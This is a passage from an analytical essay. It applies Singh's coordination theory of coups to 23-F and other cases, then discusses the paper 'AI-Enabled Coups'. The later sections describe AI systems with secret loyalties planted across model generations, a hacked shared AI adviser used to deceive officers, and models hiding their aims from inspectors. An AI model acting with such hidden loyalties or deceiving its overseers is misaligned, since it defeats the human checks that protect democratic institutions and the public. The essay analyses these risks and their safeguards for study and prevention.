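The Soviet case is better evidence, because the theories predict different outcomes. In August 1991 the plotters had the support of the top commanders and far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president who led the resistance. Both the battle theory and the link with rank suggest that they would win. According to Orbach's summary, Yeltsin's side persuaded the army and the public that the plotters were weak and that their troops were deserting them. The plotters became almost certain that their men would disobey, and cancelled the attack on parliament. Singh's theory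 explains this well, but the plotters may have been right about their men. If many soldiers were unwilling to shoot, their preferences mattered too.

In Turkey's failed coup of 2016, the rebels took over the state broadcaster and still lost, which seems to count against Singh's advice about broadcasting. President Erdoğan spoke to the country through an aide's phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties condemned the coup. Orbach concludes that Singh's emphasis on capturing the broadcaster is dated and that Singh underrates street protest. I think the first criticism applies more to the tactic than to the theory, since Erdoğan's call went out on live television and gave everyone a rival public signal. The crowds are a bigger problem for the theory, because Singh thought that civilians mattered little unless they could influence officers, and in Turkey they physically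 got in the way.

### Coups by very small forces

Expectations should matter most in small coups, because a few dozen men cannot defeat an army. On 31 December 1981 Jerry Rawlings, a former flight lieutenant, overthrew Ghana's elected government with a small band of soldiers. He had already led the country for a few months after a coup in 1979, so officers had good reason to take him seriously. He was also popular with ordinary soldiers, so it is hard to separate what they expected from what they wanted.

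An earlier Ghanaian attempt, in 1967, nearly succeeded in the same way. Junior officers took control of the broadcasts and created what Singh calls a "fog of coup", which discouraged senior officers from resisting. Then middle-ranking officers loyal to the government confronted and arrested the plotters. The Strategy Bridge's review finds it odd that Singh uses this case to support his theory, since loyalty seems to have mattered more than messaging. The case still partly fits the theory, because the fog explains why the coup got so far with so few men, though not why some officers resisted anyway.

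The February 1964 coup in Gabon failed by Singh's one-week rule, though people often cite it as a successful coup by a small force. About 150 soldiers and gendarmes arrested President Léon M'ba and made him concede defeat on the radio, and the rest of the army did not resist. But French troops landed and restored him within about two days. They were willing to fight regardless of which side Gabonese officers expected to win. Singh's theory works best when all the armed groups involved would rather avoid fighting each other.

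### The captains general as a coordination game

Quiñones Maldonado (2023), in *¿Por qué los golpes de estados fallan?*, applies Singh's theory to six events of 23-F. She argues that the captains general stayed neutral while they waited for one of them to act, and that if one had joined Milans, the rest would probably have followed.

Quintana Lacaci's note fits this well, because he thought the commanders in Barcelona, La Coruña and Zaragoza were each taking their cue from another region. In the example's terms, these generals were somewhere between one third and three quarters.

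The plotters did little to make other officers expect the coup to succeed. Milans telephoned his colleagues one by one, and any of them could check his claims by ringing the palace. Brunete soldiers held the state television headquarters for part of the evening, but the plotters never used it to announce that the army had joined them. Tejero did claim that four military regions had accepted Milans, which is the sort of statement that Singh recommends, but he said it to his own guards inside the Congress.

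The generals' waiting also helped the king more than it helped Milans. In Ghana, Rawlings could take over the government while other officers stood by. Tejero held the deputies and the cabinet, but the king, the joint chiefs and the stand-in government were still free to give orders. A general who kept his troops in barracks was both acquiescing in the coup and obeying the army chief of staff. The plotters needed active participation, especially from the Brunete division, but did not get it.

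Quiñones Maldonado is less convincing when she treats the king's broadcast as the decisive event, because most of the army had already chosen a side by then. There were only eleven captains general, all reachable by telephone, so calls and the palace's written instruction could have had much of the effect on them that a broadcast has on a whole army.

She also suggests that gunfire on live radio put officers off, because they tend to reject the side that behaves recklessly. This is plausible, but she cites no captain general who said the shots changed his mind.

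The theory also helps explain why the leniency after Operation Galaxia was dangerous. If L falls from 10 to 5 in the example, the threshold drops from two thirds to one half. By giving Tejero only seven months, the court signalled to every other discontented officer that the punishment for failure was light. In Capozza's model, undecided officers commit early because the winners purge the losers. Spanish generals had seen no purge, so they also had less to fear from waiting.

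### Loyalty and legitimacy

Singh's theory doesn't easily explain why three captains general refused from the start. Their loyalty mattered well beyond their own regions, because several of their colleagues were watching Burgos or Madrid. Expectations may have decided what the waiting generals did, but those expectations depended partly on the three who had already decided.

Orbach describes a close parallel in Japan. In February 1936 junior officers killed several political leaders and occupied much of central Tokyo. The army's leaders were divided, and some undecided officers began to think that the rebels would win. Then the emperor ordered the army to put down the revolt and threatened to lead the Imperial Guard against it himself. Even officers who sympathised with the rebels could not openly defy him, and the revolt ended within days.

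Juan Carlos had nothing like the emperor's divine status, but his refusal could work in the same two ways. Some officers obeyed him out of loyalty. Others could see that their colleagues would obey him, which made the coup unlikely to succeed. These motives are very hard to tell apart from the outside because both lead to the same action.

This is why Anderson thinks that game theory has to start from a society's ideas about legitimacy. In some countries coups are almost routine, and in others they are an outrageous break with the past. Orbach makes a similar point about the plot against Hitler in July 1944. The conspirators kept telling other officers that the whole army was with them, but once it was clear that Hitler had survived, nobody believed them. Officers' beliefs about the regime limited what the plotters could make them expect.

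Singh could reply that expectations are still the immediate cause. I agree, but his claim that ideology hardly matters is too strong, because grievances matter too. Without the anger that had built up in the Spanish army since Franco's death, far fewer officers would have waited to see who won.

### Rival security forces

Many rulers protect themselves by creating armed forces outside the regular army, such as presidential guards or militias, a strategy called counterbalancing. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) describe it as a way to make it harder for plotters to coordinate. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin finds that counterbalancing makes coups less likely to succeed. But it also causes resentment in the regular army, which can provoke new attempts, and it can turn a failed takeover into a civil war.

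The first finding fits Singh's theory, since plotters who must win over several separate forces will find it harder to look unstoppable. The risk of civil war fits less well. Suppose a presidential guard expects the new rulers to punish him whichever side he takes. His payoff from joining a successful coup is now −3, the same as from opposing it, so G is −3 and the threshold becomes 10/10. He will not join unless the coup is certain to succeed. Men in this position have little reason to join the side they expect to win, and may well fight a battle they expect to lose.

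Cross-country data on such measures are hard to interpret. Baker and colleagues estimate that regimes with more protection against coups are, if anything, weaker. They suggest that governments may adopt the protection because they are in danger.

### Measuring expectations before the outcome

The most serious problem with Singh's theory is that it can become circular, because one can always infer what officers expected from whether the coup succeeded. A fair test needs evidence of their expectations that dates from before the result was known.

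Rank and past coups meet this condition, but they are only rough stand-ins for what officers believed. Baker and colleagues estimate how uncertain participants were, but they infer it from each coup's size and whether it succeeded. They measure size crudely, treating coups recorded as conspiracies as small and coups recorded as popular as large. All 198 small coups failed, while 71 of the 82 large ones succeeded. Because none of the small coups succeeded, I suspect that the outcome influenced how coups were labeled.

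Singh's interviews are rich in detail, but he talked to the officers years later, when they knew who had won. An officer also looks better if he says he switched sides to prevent bloodshed than if he admits to ambition or fear. Singh told Democracy Paradox that even after interviewing plotters for about six hours each, and then people who knew them, he could not establish why they had launched their coups.

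Quintana Lacaci's note from the night of the coup avoids some of these problems, but several of the men he described had reason to hide their intentions from a general they knew was loyal.

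## Could AI remove a coup's need for human cooperation?

The Spanish plotters depended on people who could refuse them, and too many of those people refused or waited. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that future AI systems could do the work of most such people, so that a small group, or even one person, could seize power in an established democracy. The comparison with Spain below does not come from that paper, which does not discuss 23-F.

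Their argument starts from the fact that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, who all have some power because they can stop cooperating. When Davidson discussed the report with the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, the interviewer gave the example of Vladimir Putin, who cannot collect taxes or hold all the guns himself. If machines could do both jobs, a ruler would have much less reason to care what tax collectors and soldiers thought.

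The report considers AI systems far more capable than those of 2025. They would outperform the best human experts at weapons design, hacking, strategy and persuasion, and could control robots good enough to replace soldiers. The report estimates that by 2030 the largest AI company could have computing power of about 10²³ operations per second. Estimates for the human brain range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI used computation as efficiently as the brain does, the company could run between a million copies (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷) and ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³). Each copy could work nearly five times as many hours a year as a person, so even a million copies would do the work of about five million people.

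### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Singular loyalty means an AI workforce openly obeys one person or a small group above the law. In one of the report's scenarios, a country under threat hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The head of state insists that the robots obey him, since he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first, so the robots carry out some illegal orders. Davidson told AXRP that this could be enough for a coup even without a brilliant AI strategist, because the plan is obvious. The leader could also act in public and claim to be within his rights.

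An AI system has a secret loyalty if it covertly obeys someone other than the people it appears to serve. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely culprit is the head of an AI company. Once AI does most of the company's research, he could order it to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of systems. Each generation would then build the loyalty into the next, until a system that had it was deployed in the army. A secret loyalty would be much harder to create than an ordinary backdoor, which makes a system do one fixed thing when it meets a rare trigger. A secretly loyal system would look for any opportunity to advance its master's interests.

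Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, but the report calls this deception basic and easy to discover. Davidson also sees a lasting risk for the culprit, because somebody could run a new test on a stored copy of the model years later and expose him.

The report's third risk factor is exclusive access, where a few people keep the most capable systems to themselves. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson estimated that a company leader who diverted one per cent of its computing power could have the equivalent of a million very able people plotting for him. These AI systems would not leak the plot to a journalist. A mild form of exclusive access already exists. In 2026 Anthropic judged its Claude Mythos model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release, and gave it to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems first. The precaution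 was sensible, but it meant that a private company decided who could use the model to defend themselves.

### Whose help each route removes

The routes to a coup in the report differ mainly in which people the plotters can do without.

| Route | Whose cooperation it removes | Whose cooperation it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Military AI openly loyal to one leader | Soldiers and officers who would refuse illegal orders | The people who buy, approve and deploy the systems |
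| Military AI with a secret loyalty | Soldiers, officers and the buyers, who do not know about it | Insiders who could expose the tampering, unless AI has replaced them |
| Hacking the military's AI | The whole chain of command | Whoever controls access to the best hacking systems |
| Secretly building a new force | The existing army, and workers who might report the project | Very few people, if AI runs both design and production |
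| Replacing officials with loyal AI | Civil servants who would refuse or leak | Voters, legislators and judges, at least at first |
| Deceiving officers through a shared AI adviser | Nobody | Officers, who stand aside because they think the coup has won |

Most of these routes still need some human cooperation, but they need it earlier, when people are deciding what AI systems to build and whom those systems should obey. In the report's scenario about government, a president demands AI systems that put his directives first. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts let him go ahead. These people had their chance to refuse before the coup, when it was harder to see what they were being asked to accept.

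The last row of the table relies most on Naunihal Singh's theory that officers side with the expected winner. Davidson and colleagues also cite his work as evidence that soldiers often refuse to take part in coups. In their scenario, most officers use the same AI adviser, and a few senior officers hack it. The adviser then tells everyone at the same moment that the coup has broad support and has already succeeded, and the plotters take the main government buildings with hardly any resistance.

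An AI adviser controlled by the plotters would have suited Milans better than ringing his colleagues one by one. If each captain general knew that the others relied on the same adviser, he could guess that they had all just received the same message, which is close to common knowledge. But General Juste heard a similar claim from Torres Rojas and checked it by telephoning the palace. To prevent such a check today, plotters would have to control the telephones as well as the adviser. The report mentions hacking military communications, but each additional channel is another way for commanders to learn the truth.

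Davidson's claim that a loyal tenth of a force could be enough also depends on Singh's argument. Davidson told AXRP that the other 90 per cent of the AI systems would only have to default to inaction in a constitutional crisis. Human officers hold back because they are afraid or unsure, but a designer could build the same passivity into an AI system as a safety feature. In 1981 inaction helped the king, who was still free to give orders, but it would have helped the plotters if a tenth of the force loyal to them had already captured him.

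The report supports this claim with coups by very small forces, including one by 60 troops in Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967. It also counts the coup in Gabon as a success, although French troops soon reversed it. Gabon illustrates how the loyal tenth loses if even one capable force outside its control decides to fight.

### The refusals of 1981

Automation would have helped the Spanish plotters most with problems on their own side. Tejero kept Armada out of the chamber because he disliked Armada's list of ministers, and machines obedient to Armada would have let him in. Milans would not have needed to hide from the hardliners what government they were installing. In 1978 a major reported Operation Galaxia to his superior, and on the second morning of the 1981 coup some of Tejero's men deserted through a window. An AI workforce loyal to the plotters would not have informed on them or deserted.

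Armada would still have needed the deputies to vote for him, and then the country to accept the result. But his plan relied more on persuading frightened politicians than on force, so Tejero's refusal to cooperate may have hurt his chances more than any other refusal.

The Brunete division is a harder case, because the outcome depends on whom the machines obey. Torres Rojas had no authority over the division in 1981 and could only claim that the king was behind him. If its tanks had driven themselves but still obeyed Juste, the division's commander, he could have stopped them just as he did. He would have been powerless only if the plotters had secretly arranged for the tanks to obey someone else.

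Even if each of the eleven captains general had commanded a robot army, they would also still have had to guess what the others would do. They might have been more willing to fight, since a battle between machines would be easier to order than one between soldiers of the same army. Partial automation could therefore make a failed coup more likely to turn into a civil war.

Automated forces openly loyal to the head of state, which Davidson and colleagues find especially worrying, would probably have ended 23-F sooner. Ara's *February 23* says that Milans's soldiers kept up their operation in Valencia even after the king had intervened. Machines that put the king's orders first would have returned to barracks at once, but they would also have stormed the Cortes if he had ordered it. Quintana Lacaci said he would have done the same, so he was no safer than the machines in this respect.

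Powell recalls that Spain's 1923 coup succeeded with the king's tacit acquiescence and met almost no opposition. In 1981 the king's refusal to support the coup mattered because so many officers would follow him. It would matter much less against machines the plotters controlled, because a royal broadcast would not affect them. The plotters also used the king's name to win people over, and they would have less use for it if they needed fewer people.

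### After the takeover

A junta can control the whole army and still be unable to run the country. Davidson gave AXRP the example of a military regime in Ghana that handed power back to a more democratic government because discontent was so widespread. The regime needed the rest of society to cooperate, and its soldiers were part of that society.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* argues that the need for human cooperation would stop being a check on power if AI did all the economic and military work. People would have no valuable labour to withhold, so strikes would achieve nothing. Governments might also get most of their revenue from AI companies, and would then have less reason to keep voters healthy, educated and content.

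This is probably right about a fully automated economy, but to get there the plotters would have to replace nurses, lorry drivers and power-station engineers as well as the armoured division a coup needs, or survive until somebody could. A leader who seized power halfway through that process would still face something like Ghana's problem. Most Spaniards stayed at home on the night of 23 February, so 23-F never tested whether mass refusal could have brought down a junta.

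### Partly automated forces and rival AI systems

No country had a fully robotic army in 2026, and one may never exist in the simple form the scenarios describe. Davidson and colleagues reply that plotters would need only part of the armed forces, provided the rest did not intervene. This is fair, but plotters in a half-automated army would still have to convince thousands of officers that resistance was pointless.

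Davidson raised a further difficulty on the AXRP podcast. A real automated military would consist of hundreds of different AI systems running hundreds of kinds of equipment, with contractors and security staff checking the designs. He said it might be too hard for a company's AI to build hidden control into all of it. This difficulty applies mainly to a coup by an AI company, because a head of state does not have to hide anything and could ask for obedience in the contract.

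Another objection is that the defenders would have AI too. Davidson answers that equally intelligent AI would not give them equal control. A parliament might have an excellent AI adviser, but it could not load its own software onto the army's robots, and the adviser would have no legal power to give orders. If the plotters had exclusive access to the most capable AI, the defenders' AI would also be less intelligent.

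Having several competing suppliers would help more. Davidson suggests that two companies could check each other's models for secret loyalties, or that one company's AI could operate a robot while the other's could switch it off. The protection is weaker if both suppliers use the same underlying AI to design their products, because one hidden loyalty could then spread to both. It also does little against singular loyalty, because a president entitled to set the specification can set the same one for every supplier.

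The plotters' AI might also turn on them. A system that can fool outside inspectors could also be fooling its owner, and Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, thought this should frighten any company leader with a comfortable life to lose. Davidson was not convinced. He argued that teaching a model to pass particular tests does not show that it could pass harder ones it has never seen, which the owner would keep secret. He conceded that a leader planning a coup would have to spread his AI through the army faster than he otherwise would, and that fear of losing control of it might hold him back.

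A leader who wrongly trusts his AI won't have that fear, so his coup can succeed and the AI can displace him later. Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at roughly ten per cent, and called the number "very made up". He reached it partly by imagining two necessary steps, each with a 40 per cent chance, which multiply to 16 per cent. Neither figure rests on data, so the estimate mostly reflects how seriously he takes the risk.

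### Can a machine refuse an order?

If AI systems replace soldiers, they could in principle refuse to take part in a coup, as soldiers can. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train AI systems to obey the law and reject requests to help with a coup. But plotters rarely call what they are doing a coup. Tejero entered the chamber in the king's name, and Milans said he was keeping order until the king sent instructions. An AI system trained to reject coups might still have helped them if it had believed these claims.

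The report warns that AI systems will often have less information about the situation than a person on the spot and will be easier to fool. A commander could also use his own AI to search for a legal argument that the army's systems would accept, including loopholes that a human officer would dismiss. Spain's constitution didn't make clear how military authority was divided between king and government, and that ambiguity could have been used in such an argument. With the cabinet held hostage, an AI system that strictly followed the law would also have had to decide whether to take orders from Laína's unelected stand-in government.

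Too much obedience to the law can also be dangerous. Filan pointed out that the United States began with an illegal breakaway, and that people living under a dictatorship may need to break its laws. Davidson accepted the point. As one possible remedy, he considered having AI systems follow whatever they predict the Supreme Court would decide in good faith. He also noted that a state that automates its army will settle these questions one way or another, even if nobody has thought about them.

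Armies have mostly left the decision to people. When Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025, military AI systems only followed instructions, and their human operators were responsible for staying within the law. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, announced in 2023, aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within about two years. Such drones let fewer people direct more of an army's force, though they do not replace the soldiers a coup would need at home.

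AI companies have begun to write down when their models should refuse. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training, forbids Claude to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power, even if Anthropic asks. Much like Davidson, the company reasons that power grabs used to need many people's help, and it wants Claude to refuse as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. However, the constitution covers only models on general release, and a model built for a specialised purpose could have different rules.

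In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its guidance, the Model Spec, to make faithfulness to human intent the foundation, within firm boundaries set by the company and subject to human oversight. An AI that tries to do what its users want will serve most of them well. If the user is plotting a coup, whether the AI helps depends on those boundaries and on whether training makes it keep to them under pressure.

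### Keeping the power to refuse

Several of the safeguards Davidson and colleagues propose would restore human roles that automation might remove. An army could give each junior officer a small group of autonomous weapons, so that a general could command a large force only through human subordinates. This would recreate the situation in 1981, when Milans could give orders in Valencia but not in Zaragoza. Alternatively, moving a large group of weapons could require approval from several senior people, and a court could veto the order.

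More tentatively, the authors suggest banning autonomous weapons from firing on a country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to deal with any uprising. They also want an off-switch that does not depend on the AI's own judgment. The switch would be useful against an AI with a secret loyalty, but whoever held it could also disable the forces defending the government.

Other proposals protect people's chance to object before anything is deployed. Independent auditors would have access to the training data and the models' inner workings so they could check the models for secret loyalties. Companies would keep records of how their staff use the most capable systems. Legislators and courts would have their own highly capable AI so they could understand what a president or a company was asking them to approve.

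A determined leader could dismantle many of these safeguards on his way to power. Davidson and colleagues answer that he would have to do so in front of people who stood to lose by it, and that some leaders would consider a coup only if an easy opportunity came up. 80,000 Hours notes that giving a government more oversight of AI companies makes a coup by a company harder but could make one by government officials easier.
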